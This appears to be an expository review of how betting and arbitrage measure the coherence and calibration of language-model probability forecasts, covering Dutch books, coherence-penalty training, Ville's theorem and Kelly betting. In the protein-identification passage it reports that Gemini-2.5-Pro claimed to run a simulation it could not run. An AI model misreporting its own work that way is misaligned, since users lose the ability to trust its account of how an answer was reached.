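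A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes seven of the ten checks, which may explain the differences between them. It fails only "but", where 0.5 would have to equal 1, and the two conditional checks, where 0.5 times 0.5 would have to equal 0.5. These three checks have the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. The pattern is weaker on the site questions, where "but" has a correlation of only 0.20. Still, it suggests that a coherence check is a poor indicator of accuracy if a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything.

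### Fourteen questions about one share

Andrews and Sarkar tested much newer models in September 2026, using the arbitrage profit. They drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two shares for each day, giving 100 cases. They gave the model each share's returns over the previous 60 days but not the company's name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with cut-offs at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges can form 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events, and the model priced each one in a separate session.

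The fifteen models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had the lowest mean profit, 0.0021 per unit of stake. None of the newer commercial models had a lower one, at least at their default reasoning settings. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.199. These profits can also be read as the smallest correction that would make a model's probabilities coherent. In an average case, at least one of Mistral Small's 14 probabilities would have to move by about 20 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

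Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed guaranteed profits above its average in some cases. A bettor could guarantee a profit of at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases, at least 0.005 in 15 and at least 0.01 in 6.

The models' accuracy varied far less than the guaranteed profit they allowed. Their mean Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, while the largest mean profit was about 100 times the smallest. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in Brier score. One reason is that daily share returns leave little room for forecasting skill. If returns followed a bell curve with the past standard deviation, a forecaster who knew only this would expect a score of about 0.205 on these 14 events. On a more predictable subject, accuracy might well vary as much as coherence does.

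The two rankings nevertheless agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this agreement follows from the mathematics of the Brier score, which always improves when an incoherent forecast is moved to the nearest coherent one. For Mistral Small, the guaranteed improvement is at least 0.003 per question, which is not negligible when all fifteen models' scores are within 0.019 of each other. Some of the newer models may also have seen the actual returns in their training data, which would help their accuracy. For these reasons, and because the study covers only one subject, the correlation is weak support for using coherence to pick the more accurate of two good models.

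### What raises and lowers the profit

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions, using only GPT-OSS-120B. They chose it partly because it looked especially coherent in early trials, so the effects might be larger or smaller in other models.

Linked events raised the profit. When the model also had to price the 16 combinations of ranges for two shares on one day, the mean profit rose by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the original test. Part of that rise may come from asking more questions, so Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions each. Every set contained the four ranges for share A and four combinations of a range for A with a range for share B. In the linked sets, all four combinations involved the same range for A, so their prices had to add up to the price of that range. In the other sets, each combination involved a different range for A. The linked sets yielded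 0.0010 more profit, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

Telling the model how many of the past 60 returns fell in each range made its answers more coherent, but instructing it to count them itself made them much less coherent. This may be because a model that counts afresh in every session can get different totals, though Andrews and Sarkar do not test this explanation. Naming the company, as most people asking about a share would do, raised the guaranteed profit slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a great deal.

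Irrelevant remarks increased the guaranteed profit the most, in some cases multiplying it by about ten. At least six of the seven remarks tested had a statistically significant effect, including one about having had coffee that morning. The largest increases came from a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and from a user's optimism. The gut feeling can increase the profit by pulling every answer towards 0.70, which makes the prices of an event and its negation add up to more than 1. Even if the optimism has some basis, the 14 answers should still be consistent with one another.

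Asking the model about all 14 events at once nearly removed the incoherence. Asking about an event together with its negation also lowered the guaranteed profit, while asking about two more loosely related events together raised it. The model nearly always gives the same answer when asked the same question again, so repeating questions can't remove the incoherence, which comes mostly from stable differences between answers to different questions.

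Forecasts for the distant future were less coherent. For a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the mean profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day.

### Public events and new evidence

Larger contradictions appear when the questions concern politics and markets. Filbry and colleagues (October 2026) list some of those they found across separate chats:

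| Model | One question | Price | Related question | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | China blockades Taiwan before September 2026 | 0.35 | It does not | 0.88 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas | 0.60 | It controls at least 75% | 0.80 |
| Gemma-4-31B | At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict | 0.20 | The death toll reaches four figures | 0.10 |

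A bettor who sells Gemini both contracts on Taiwan collects $1.23 and pays out $1. The contradiction about Donbas guarantees a profit of 20 cents, and more if Russian control ends up between 70% and 75%.

Most models broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios, but this headline result is less informative than these examples. Each rule had only ten scenarios, and any deviation counted, however small. In the test for nested events, one slip anywhere among six thresholds counted as breaking the rule. One pair of supposedly equivalent questions asked whether courts would "block" or "strike down" restrictions on postal ballots, but a court can block a restriction temporarily without striking it down, so a model could reasonably give the two questions different prices.

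Most of the study tests whether models update correctly within a single conversation. In one task, the model had to identify an invented protein from measurements, given all the probabilities needed for an exact calculation. After one measurement, Gemma-4-31B without reasoning assigned probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357 to two of the candidates. The correct values were 0.967 and 0.033, which the model found exactly with reasoning on. Both pairs add up to 1, so a bettor who checked only the total would have found nothing wrong with either.

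On a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini-2.5-Pro described running one, though it had no way to, and gave 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.266. Both sets of probabilities again added up to 1.

### Confidence in factual answers

People also rely on a model's confidence in its own answers. Researchers usually evaluate this confidence by measuring calibration, but *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) argues that calibration is not enough. A model that is right on 40% of questions and always reports a confidence of 0.40 is calibrated. But if it gives three different answers when asked the same question three times, each with a confidence of 0.40, a bettor can sell it a bet on each answer for $0.40 that pays $1 if the answer is right. The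 bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, since at most one of the answers is right.

The main tests used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking and measured its confidence in three ways: the probability it stated after answering, the probability it gave to the word "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, and the share of 16 repeated answers that agreed. On 1,500 factual questions, the stated probabilities for different answers to the same question should have added up to at most 1. The total exceeded 1 by 5.1 on average, because the model gave different answers across tries and was nearly certain each time.

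That is strong evidence of incoherence, but it doesn't show that good calibration can hide incoherence, because the stated confidences were also badly calibrated, with a typical gap of 0.78 between confidence and accuracy. The agreement measure had a smaller gap of 0.25, but its values add up to 1 by construction.

The evidence against the agreement measure comes from two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Matta and colleagues compare the model's confidence on the whole question with its confidence on the second step alone, after telling it who the director was. The second step should be easier, but the model was less confident on it in 31% of cases, and they count each of these as a violation of the rules of probability.

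Many of these apparent inconsistencies may not be real. A model that wrongly believes the director is Steven Spielberg can be very sure of Spielberg's birthplace, and much less sure of the real director's birthplace when given the name. Those two confidences are coherent because they concern different people. Chance also contributes, since an agreement rate of 0.5 across 16 samples has a standard error of about 0.125.

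Stated confidence failed this check only 4.9% of the time, but the lower rate is not an improvement. A model that always states a confidence near 1 passes automatically, because the check fails only when one confidence exceeds another. Calibration and coherence can also respond differently to the same change. Asking Llama-3-8B to reason step by step cut its calibration error from 0.27 to 0.21, but the difference in its confidence between rephrased questions barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.49.

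### Correcting the answers afterwards

The trades that exploit an incoherent set of prices also point to a coherent one. Paleka and colleagues used this to build ArbitrageForecaster, a program wrapped around GPT-4o-mini. For each question it does the following:

1. It writes a related question, such as the negation or a paraphrase.
2. It gets the model's price for both.
3. It works out where an arbitrageur would move the two prices, and returns the new price for the original question.

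The program's output can still be incoherent. Suppose the model prices a question at 0.5, a paraphrase of it at 0.6 and a paraphrase of the paraphrase at 0.7. The program returns about 0.55 for the first question. For the second, it compares the model's second and third prices and returns about 0.65, so the gap between the first two questions is as wide as before. Applying the program to its own output helps. Over up to four rounds, prices became steadily more consistent on the checks the program was correcting, most of all on negation, but this took many more queries.

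Results on other checks did not reliably improve, and neither did accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better. The theorem guarantees a better total score across all the questions, including those the program made up, but a user sees only the forecast for the original question. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, lowering the first probability to 0.6 makes that forecast less accurate whenever the event happens.

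Dragonevskiy tried a similar correction on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, using 412 factual statements. Reconciling each statement with its negation raised the share of answers on the right side of 0.5 from 53% to 61%. Reconciling two phrasings lowered it from 50% to 47%. This share can fall even though the Brier score must improve. If a true statement gets 0.6 in one phrasing and 0.2 in another, averaging puts both at 0.4. The total Brier penalty falls from 0.80 to 0.72, but neither answer is on the right side of 0.5.

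### Why next-word training leaves prices dependent on phrasing

Before they become assistants, language models learn to predict the next word of existing text. Dragonevskiy argues that this objective itself rewards different prices for different phrasings. The proof generalizes the example of the two authors who disagree about a claim. Each author wrote half of the text and has a preferred style, which appears in a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of that author's text and (1 − ρ)/2 of the other's, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

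1. By Bayes' rule, a passage in the first style comes from the first author with probability (1 + ρ)/2.
2. The best possible predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in the first style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the second.
3. A bettor buys one contract at the lower price, sells one at the higher price and keeps the difference, ρ, whether or not the claim is true.

With ρ = 0.2, the prices are 0.60 and 0.40, as in the earlier example. The profit is 20 cents on a pair of contracts, or 0.10 per unit of stake, because a cap on total stake counts both trades.

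The predictor is perfectly coherent within each style but inconsistent between them. Next-word training scores each passage in its own context, so it never compares the two styles. More data or a larger model would only bring the prices closer to (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2. If the theorem describes what happens in practice, fixing the inconsistency requires further training that compares answers across phrasings.

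In the two authors' text, style is evidence of who is writing, so a predictor that ignored it would predict worse. Dragonevskiy therefore requires equal prices only across phrasings that the people deploying the model have declared equivalent, such as English and Russian versions of one question.

It can be hard to tell which questions are equivalent. Asking whether a bridge has reopened yet, rather than whether it is open, reveals that it was closed. A model should treat those questions differently, although a careless tester might list them as paraphrases. The argument works best for changes of language or answer format, which are also the ones Dragonevskiy measured. It also concerns the ideal result of next-word training, whereas the assistants people use have since had a lot of other training.

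### Training a model against a trader

Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty during training. Computing the penalty requires no outcomes or human ratings, and a trainer can include several wordings of each problem to penalize the model when its probabilities change with the wording. A second model could look for problems on which the first is likely to fail. Andrews presents the penalty only as a supplement to other training signals, because coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong.

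Dragonevskiy ran experiments along these lines after measuring how much profit there was to remove. The tests covered four small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on simple statements about capitals, mountains, rivers, ages and invented objects. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model, and the medians ranged from 0.000 to 0.024. The profit was concentrated in a minority of questions. The mean profit per unit of stake between a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format was 0.151 for the smallest Qwen model, 0.021 for the middle one and 0.064 for the largest. The largest was almost perfectly consistent on capitals, but its median profit was 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5.

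A later check found that Qwen2.5-7B was nearly certain of almost every answer, which makes the low medians less impressive. A model that always answers close to 0 or 1 passes many consistency checks for that reason alone, just as the near-certain models did in the tests of factual confidence. When such a model does contradict itself, it does so completely, which fits the figures for mountains and rivers. So in this model family, incoherence falls with size at least partly because overconfidence rises. SmolLM3-3B, from a different family, did not show the pattern. It was appropriately more confident about real things than about invented ones.

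The training experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. One group of runs learned only to judge facts correctly. In the other, the model also paid a penalty equal to a trader's best guaranteed profit from two kinds of bet:

- on a statement and its negation, half the distance of their total price from 1;
- on one statement in two formats, half the difference between the prices.

The profit on negations almost disappeared, including on statements the model had not trained on. But in two of the four runs, this happened because prices stopped tracking the truth, and accuracy on simple chains of comparisons fell to the level of guessing. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse, both of which leave the trader no guaranteed profit. In one, every price moved to 0.5. In the other, prices became extreme and agreed with each other but were unrelated to the facts.

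A second experiment added a calibration term, the squared error of the price on statements with known answers. The third column of the table comes from the first experiment, and the other columns come from the second.

| | Untrained | Facts only | Facts and trader | Facts, trader and calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | – | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
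| Mean profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

Eight of the ten runs with the calibration term met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set beforehand, and another narrowly missed it. The calibration term was probably the main reason, but it may not be the only one, because the second experiment also gave the trader's profit a smaller weight and kept the best version of the model from each run. Four further runs restored the original weight and still did well, which leaves only the selection of versions as a rival explanation.

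The trader was still necessary, because runs with the calibration term alone had a mean profit between formats of 0.137, no better than runs trained only on facts. The term alone did cut the profit on negations by more than half. The approach also worked on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, where the profit between formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061. It was less reliable at 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs ended with 51% accuracy on facts, though a few exploratory runs with different weights avoided this.

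In all these experiments, Dragonevskiy told the trader which statements were related. A deployed system would face free text, where the profitable bets must first be found. In a further test, a small neural network had to divide its stake among four genuine opportunities and four decoys that paired unrelated statements. It learned to put 75% of the stake on the genuine ones, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as before.

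None of this training involved forecasts. The statements about real things were already true or false, so the best answer was always 0 or 1, and the trainer could supply it. An election next year has no known answer to tie prices to the facts, so the calibration term would have to come from earlier questions that have since settled. Training on settled forecasts may even remove some of the incoherence that the trader is meant to penalize. Andrews reports that when Chandak and colleagues, in 2025, rewarded a model only for forecasting real outcomes well, its arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell.

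## Game-theoretic probability and the limited budget

A Dutch book involves no risk, because the profit is certain before any event happens. Most forecasting errors are harder to exploit. A forecaster who gives 0.70 to events that happen 60% of the time may be coherent, and a bettor who sells contracts at that price will lose on most questions. The bettor can still get rich, but so can a lucky bettor with no insight. To tell them apart, Ville compared the winnings with the money the bettor had put at risk.

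### Von Mises's gambler and Ville's

Ville was criticising Richard von Mises, who from 1919 tried to found probability on frequencies in infinite sequences. For von Mises, a sequence of coin tosses is random if the share of heads settles at some limit, and settles at the same limit in any subsequence that a gambler could pick out using only the earlier tosses. A sequence that alternates heads and tails fails, because a gambler can pick out every second toss and get only tails.

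In *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, Bienvenu and Shen (2009) restate this as a casino game with a fair coin. Von Mises's gambler starts with nothing, may go into unlimited debt, and bets exactly $1 on each toss she chooses. She wins if her average gain per bet does not shrink to zero. Ville's gambler starts with $1, may bet any amount up to what she has, and wins if her capital grows without limit.

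Ville showed that von Mises's gambler misses something. For any countable list of rules for picking subsequences, he constructed a sequence that passes them all, yet in which tails never takes the lead at any point. Nobody would expect that of a fair coin. Ville's gambler can profit from it:

- If the lead of heads grows without limit, she bets a small fixed sum on heads every time. Her capital rises and falls with the lead, so it never drops below $1.
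- If the lead keeps returning to some lowest level, the toss after each return must be heads, so she can double her money each time. If she does not know the level, she can divide her dollar among the possible ones.

Von Mises's gambler can make money here too, but so slowly that her average gain does not stay above zero. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) describes Ville's work as a near-fatal blow to von Mises's theory. But according to Bienvenu and Shen, the probabilist William Feller saw no reason for the change of definition when he reviewed one of Ville's first papers.

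Ville used the word "martingale" for both the gambler's strategy and the resulting capital. The American mathematician Joseph Doob borrowed the concept but dropped the betting story, and most textbooks now present martingales without it. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk brought the betting back in a 2001 book. Ville had derived his prices from a probability distribution fixed in advance. *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer 2006) explains that the newer framework lets a forecaster set each price as play proceeds, so it also covers forecasters who have no such distribution.

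### Why the bettor may not go into debt

In the betting game, the bettor may not place any bet that could push their capital below zero. Vovk and Shafer (2005) note in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* that without a limit of this kind, a bettor could recoup any loss by borrowing more and betting more.

A bettor with unlimited credit can be practically certain of a profit even when the price is exactly right, by doubling the stake after each loss. Suppose a coin is fair and heads is priced at 0.50, which gives even odds. The bettor stakes $1 on heads, then $2 after a loss, then $4, and so on, and is $1 ahead after the first heads. A budget of $1,023 covers only ten losses in a row. The chance of winning $1 is then 1,023 in 1,024, but the win multiplies the budget by only 1.001.

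In *Testing by betting while borrowing and bargaining*, Wang, Koolen and Ramdas (2024) asked whether a tester could let bettors borrow and demand larger winnings in return. If the required amount depends only on current debt, it has to be higher even for bettors who never borrow. Alternatively, the tester can divide the winnings by the bettor's past leverage, so that borrowed money adds nothing to the evidence. For example, someone with $1 who borrows another, stakes both on heads and wins now holds $4. The leverage was 2, so the result counts as $2, the same as if the bettor had staked only their own dollar.

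### Ville's inequality

Suppose that the forecasts are right, meaning that each price equals the probability of the event given everything the bettor knows when placing the bet. Ville's inequality states that the bettor's capital then has a chance of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The chance of ever multiplying the budget by 20 is at most 5%. The proof is short:

1. Let the bettor stop as soon as the capital reaches 1/α, and keep the money.
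2. Since the prices are right, every bet gains nothing on average. The expected capital after N questions is therefore still 1.
3. Let c be the chance that the bettor has reached the target by question N. Those cases contribute at least c/α to the expected capital. All other cases contribute at least 0, because the bettor cannot be in debt.
4. So c/α is at most 1, and c is at most α. This is true for every N, so it is also true of the chance of ever reaching the target.

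A tester doesn't have to fix the number of questions in advance. The tester can check the capital after each question and stop at the most favourable moment, and the 5% limit still applies. This is why statisticians use capital processes as tests, called test martingales or, more generally, e-processes. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called the result the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps playing to try to win the casino's whole capital will probably fail.

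The true chance can be well below α. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the whole difference. When every price is exactly right, the difference comes from capital above the target at the moment of crossing and capital left over in runs that never cross. If a bettor stakes everything on heads at each toss of a fair coin, the chance of reaching 4 is exactly 1 in 4. To reach 5, the bettor has to reach 8, which has a chance of 1 in 8, well below the limit of 1 in 5. Keeping money in reserve also lowers the chance. A bettor who always keeps at least half the starting capital has at most a 1 in 3 chance of doubling it, instead of 1 in 2.

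### Ville's theorem

The inequality also has a converse. For any event that the forecaster's probabilities make unlikely, some strategy multiplies the budget by a large factor if the event happens. The bettor chooses stakes that keep the capital equal to the starting budget times the event's current probability divided by its original probability. If the event happens, its probability ends at 1, so the bettor finishes with the starting budget divided by the original probability.

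For example, a fair coin lands heads at least nine times in ten tosses with probability 11/1,024. The bettor starts with $1 and stakes 82 cents on heads in the first toss. If it lands heads, the probability of getting at least nine heads rises from 11/1,024 to 20/1,024, and the bettor's capital rises from $1 to $1.82. If at least nine of the ten tosses land heads, the bettor ends with about $93.

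Over an infinite sequence this becomes Ville's theorem: an event has probability zero exactly when some strategy that never risks debt becomes infinitely rich whenever the event happens. One direction follows from the inequality. If a strategy becomes infinitely rich whenever the event happens, its capital passes every target 1/α, so the event's probability is below every positive α. For the other direction, a bettor can enclose the event in wider events with probabilities of at most 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, each of which can be confirmed after finitely many tosses if it happens. The bettor puts half the budget on the first wider event, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on. If the original event happens, all the wider ones do too, and these bets grow to at least 2, 4, 8 and so on times the original budget.

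### The law of large numbers as a betting strategy

Ville's theorem says that a strategy exists. For the classical laws of probability, Shafer and Vovk also describe strategies explicitly. The law of large numbers says that the share of heads in tosses of a fair coin tends to one half. In betting form, either the share tends to one half or a certain bettor becomes infinitely rich. Shafer outlines the strategy:

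1. Open an account that always stakes a fraction ε of its money on heads at even odds. Heads multiplies it by 1 + ε and tails by 1 − ε.
2. Open infinitely many such accounts with smaller and smaller ε, dividing the budget among them.
3. Open the same accounts for tails.

With ε = 0.1, the account grows whenever the share of heads stays above about 52.5%. If the share is 55%, the account grows about 150-fold over 1,000 tosses. Any lasting excess of heads, however small, makes some account with a smaller ε grow without limit. The share must therefore settle at exactly one half if no account is to grow without limit.

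No tester has infinitely many questions, so the finite version is more useful. Suppose the coin will be tossed 2,000 times. On each toss, the bettor backs whichever side is ahead and stakes one thousandth of the original budget times that side's lead. After n tosses the capital is (2,000 − n + lead²)/2,000 of the original budget, which is never negative. If heads comes up 1,100 times, the lead is 200 and the bettor finishes with 20 times the budget. So either the share of heads ends up between 45% and 55%, or the bettor finishes with at least 20 times the budget.

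The argument also holds when the coin is biased or the price varies. Shafer reports the general result that a bettor can play safely so that either the frequency of events comes close to the average forecast or the bettor's capital becomes very large. So if this bettor will not get rich, the forecaster's probabilities will match frequencies on average.

### Cournot's principle in betting form

These theorems do not determine what will happen in the world. Vovk and Shafer prove that a bettor could lose every bet, so no strategy is certain to succeed. The bettor could also win every bet and double their capital each time. As Shafer stresses, Ville's inequality is only mathematics and cannot justify any inference by itself.

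Traditionally, the missing step was Cournot's principle, which says that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Jacob Bernoulli used the idea in a book published in 1713. In 1843, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot added that this is the only way probability connects to the world. Émile Borel, Paul Lévy and Andrei Kolmogorov adopted some form of the principle. Borel proposed treating a probability of one in a million as negligible on the human scale, and one in 10¹⁵ as negligible on the terrestrial scale.

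The betting form of the principle is that we should not expect a strategy that never risks debt to multiply its budget by a large factor. When a probability distribution covers all the events, Ville's results show that this is equivalent to the older principle. The betting form also applies to a forecaster that gives one price at a time, as a language model does.

The original principle has had many critics. In Shafer's history, the Victorian logician John Venn and the Austrian mathematician Emanuel Czuber both objected that unlikely things do happen. De Finetti agreed that people should act as if a very improbable event will not occur, but he thought this followed from what a probability is and needed no extra principle. *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* (Shafer, 2024) quotes Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms, who call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy".

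The usual counterexample to the principle that extremely unlikely events do not happen is a lottery. Drawing 5 numbers out of 90 gives 43,949,268 combinations. Each is extremely unlikely, yet one of them must come up. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) concedes that the principle fails as usually stated and adds three conditions: someone must name the event before the draw, the draw must take place only once, and there must not be too many such events.

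Betting makes these conditions harder to overlook. Nobody can place a bet without naming the event first, and a bettor who buys every ticket at its fair price gets back exactly what the tickets cost. But the problem returns when many people test the same forecaster. Suppose 100 testers each start with $1, and one ends up with $100 while the other 99 lose everything. The winner's record looks impressive, but the group as a whole only broke even, so its combined results are no evidence against the forecaster.

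Shafer, writing in 2026 about forecasters that may be theories, people or AI systems, adds that how much a bettor must gain to discredit a forecaster depends partly on the reputations of those involved. Cautious, expert betting over many rounds is more persuasive than a single wild guess that succeeded.

In the same article, Shafer replaces the claim that unlikely events will not happen with the inductive claim that a forecaster who has withstood certain betting strategies will withstand similar ones in future. This avoids the lottery objection and seems more defensible, but it gives a forecaster credit only for the kinds of test it has already passed. The induction is weaker for a new version of a language model or a new subject. A good record may not even reflect knowledge of the subject, because a forecaster who can anticipate the bettor's strategy can set prices that prevent the bettor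 from profiting, as Perdomo and Recht (2025) explain in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*.

### How fast an informed bettor can grow rich

Suppose a forecaster prices an event at p, and a bettor with capital K believes its probability is r. Let the bettor buy b = K(r − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts at price p, each paying 1 if the event happens, where a negative b means selling. The bettor's capital is then multiplied by r/p if the event happens and by (1 − r)/(1 − p) if it does not. Every bet the bettor can afford corresponds to some r between 0 and 1, so any strategy that never risks more than the bettor has amounts to a rival forecast.

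Over many questions these factors multiply, so the long-run growth of the capital depends on the average of their logarithms:

g = q ln(r/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

The derivative with respect to r is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero when r = q. The bettor therefore does best by betting according to the true probability. The growth rate is then

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

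which is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the true and the stated probability. It is 0 when the two are equal and positive otherwise. J. L. Kelly of Bell Labs published this result in 1956, and this way of choosing stakes is now known as Kelly betting. Williams (2026), in *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game*, derives the same result for outcomes of any kind.

In the case that opened this section, the price is 0.70 and the true frequency is 0.60. For each dollar of capital, the informed bettor sells 0.476 contracts:

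- If the event happens, the capital is multiplied by 0.60/0.70 = 0.857.
- If it does not happen, the capital is multiplied by 0.40/0.30 = 1.333.
- The average log growth is 0.6 ln 0.857 + 0.4 ln 1.333 = 0.0226 per question, or about 2.3%.

A twentyfold gain requires log growth of ln 20 = 3.00, which takes about 133 questions. No cleverer method would be much faster. When questions are independent, any test that wrongly rejects a good forecaster at most 5% of the time and is certain to reject this bad one eventually needs on average at least ln 20 divided by the relative entropy, which is also about 133 questions. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove this lower limit in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*.

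Any single run can differ a lot from this average. After 133 questions, the informed bettor has lost money in about 12% of runs. In roughly two-thirds of runs, the budget has grown by a factor of between 1.7 and 240. Kelly betting is also not the best choice for every purpose. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) shows that over a limited number of rounds, a gambler has to trade faster growth against a better chance of success.

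Staking more does not help. A bettor who sold as many contracts as the budget allows would have the highest expected capital, because each event that did not happen would multiply the bettor's capital by 3.33. But the bettor would lose everything the first time an event did happen, and the chance of surviving ten questions is about 1 in 10,000.

In practice the bettor does not know the true probability either. *KellyBench* (2026) writes the growth rate as D(q, p) − D(q, r), so the bettor's own error comes straight off the gain. With the price still at 0.70 and the true probability at 0.60, different beliefs lead to the following results:

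| Bettor's belief | Stake, compared with the best | Factor if event happens | Factor if not | Log growth per question | Questions for a twentyfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | half | 0.929 | 1.167 | 0.0172 | 174 |
| 0.60 | equal | 0.857 | 1.333 | 0.0226 | 133 |
| 0.50 | double | 0.714 | 1.667 | 0.0024 | about 1,220 |
| 0.45 | two and a half times | 0.643 | 1.833 | −0.0226 | capital shrinks |

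All four bettors know that the price is too high, but the last one loses money. Overestimating the forecaster's error is much more costly than underestimating it, as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) also points out. That article describes Kelly growth as the difference between the bettor's log score and the forecaster's. A bettor therefore gains in the long run only by scoring better than the forecaster.

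Williams gives an example using recordings from mouse neurons that fire according to the direction of the animal's head. One model used head direction to predict the number of spikes in each 50-millisecond interval, and it bet against a baseline that assumed a constant rate. The model multiplied its capital by 20 in about 120 milliseconds of recording for a strongly tuned neuron, and in about 11 seconds for a moderately tuned one. For a weakly tuned neuron, it never reached that multiple. The model's own probabilities implied a small steady gain, but its capital drifted slightly downwards, probably because it had fitted noise in the training data.

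A bettor who does not know whether a forecast is too high or too low can split the budget. Suppose the bettor uses half to bet that the true probability is 0.60 and half to bet that it is 0.80. The half that is right has to grow fortyfold for the total to reach 20 times the starting budget, which takes about 163 questions instead of 133. This increase is modest, but it grows as the bettor splits the budget among more possibilities.

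Small errors take far longer to detect. The growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so a twentyfold gain would take about 560 questions if the price were 0.65 instead of 0.70, and about 14,300 if it were 0.61. Errors are easier to detect when prices are near 0 or 1. If an event happens 95% of the time but has a price of 0.99, the bettor makes a twentyfold gain in about 73 questions, whereas a four-point error at a price of 0.50 takes about 935. A test with a few hundred questions can therefore detect gross overconfidence in a language model, but is of little use for detecting errors of one or two percentage points.

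### Other limits on a bettor

A limited budget is easy to confuse with limits on stakes, information or computing power, which have different effects.

A cap on stakes limits how much the bettor can trade, but not how much the bettor can lose over time. This matters for risky bets but not for a Dutch book, which cannot lose, so Andrews and Sarkar could measure arbitrage profit with a cap alone. Selling one contract per question at 0.70 earns an average of 10 cents if the true frequency is 0.60, or about $13 over 133 questions. But if 0.70 is exactly right, the bettor still has about a one in three chance of being at least $20 ahead after 10,000 questions, and with unlimited credit is certain to be $20 ahead at some point. A dollar profit therefore means little unless we know what budget would have covered the losses along the way.

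Ville's inequality assumes that the prices are right given everything the bettor knows. Suppose a forecaster gives every event a probability of 0.60, when half of the events really have a probability of 0.90 and the other half 0.30. The forecaster is calibrated, and a bettor who cannot tell the two kinds of event apart cannot profit on average. A bettor who can tell them apart gains 0.205 in log capital per question, enough for a twentyfold gain in about 15 questions. Kelly showed that the growth such a clue makes possible equals the mutual information between the clue and the outcome. A tester who has read this week's news might therefore make a large profit against a language model trained last year. The profit would show that the model's forecasts are out of date, but they could still have been reasonable given the information it had.

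**Computing power.** Ville's theorem shows that a winning strategy exists against any event of probability zero, but not that anyone can find it or carry it out. Ville said in a 1984 interview that more complicated laws of probability need longer strategies. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.10 to the claim that the trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. A bettor with a fast enough computer can work out the digit and profit for certain even on a small budget, which a rich bettor with only pencil and paper cannot do. The theory of logical inductors limits both the losses and the computing power of its bettors.

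## Testing calibration by betting

A tester can check calibration alone by letting the bettor see only the stated probability. Against the forecaster who said 0.60 for two different kinds of event, only a bettor who could tell the kinds apart made money. A bettor who sees only the probability can't tell them apart, so this test doesn't measure whether the forecaster missed other things it should have known.

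### Calibration error as a profit

Suppose a forecaster uses only three prices, and a bettor may buy or sell at most one contract per question:

| Price | Share of questions | How often the events happen | Best stake | Average profit per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 30% | 30% | buy one | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 40% | 50% | none | 0 |
| 0.90 | 30% | 75% | sell one | 0.15 |

Across all questions, the bettor earns an average of 7.5 cents. This is also the forecaster's expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, which is the average distance between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

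Expected calibration error equals the largest average profit available to a bettor whose stakes depend only on the stated probability. If events priced at p happen with frequency q(p), a stake u(p) between −1 and 1 earns u(p)(q(p) − p) on average. The bettor does best by buying one contract when q(p) is above p and selling one when it is below, which earns |q(p) − p|. Averaging this profit over all forecasts gives the expected calibration error.

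### Smooth stakes

This bettor may treat two nearly equal prices in opposite ways, which makes the measure erratic. Suppose half of all events happen, and a forecaster says 0.49 before each one that will happen and 0.51 before each one that won't. A bettor who buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51 earns 51 cents every time, so the calibration error is 0.51. Yet moving every forecast by 0.01, to 0.50, would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated.

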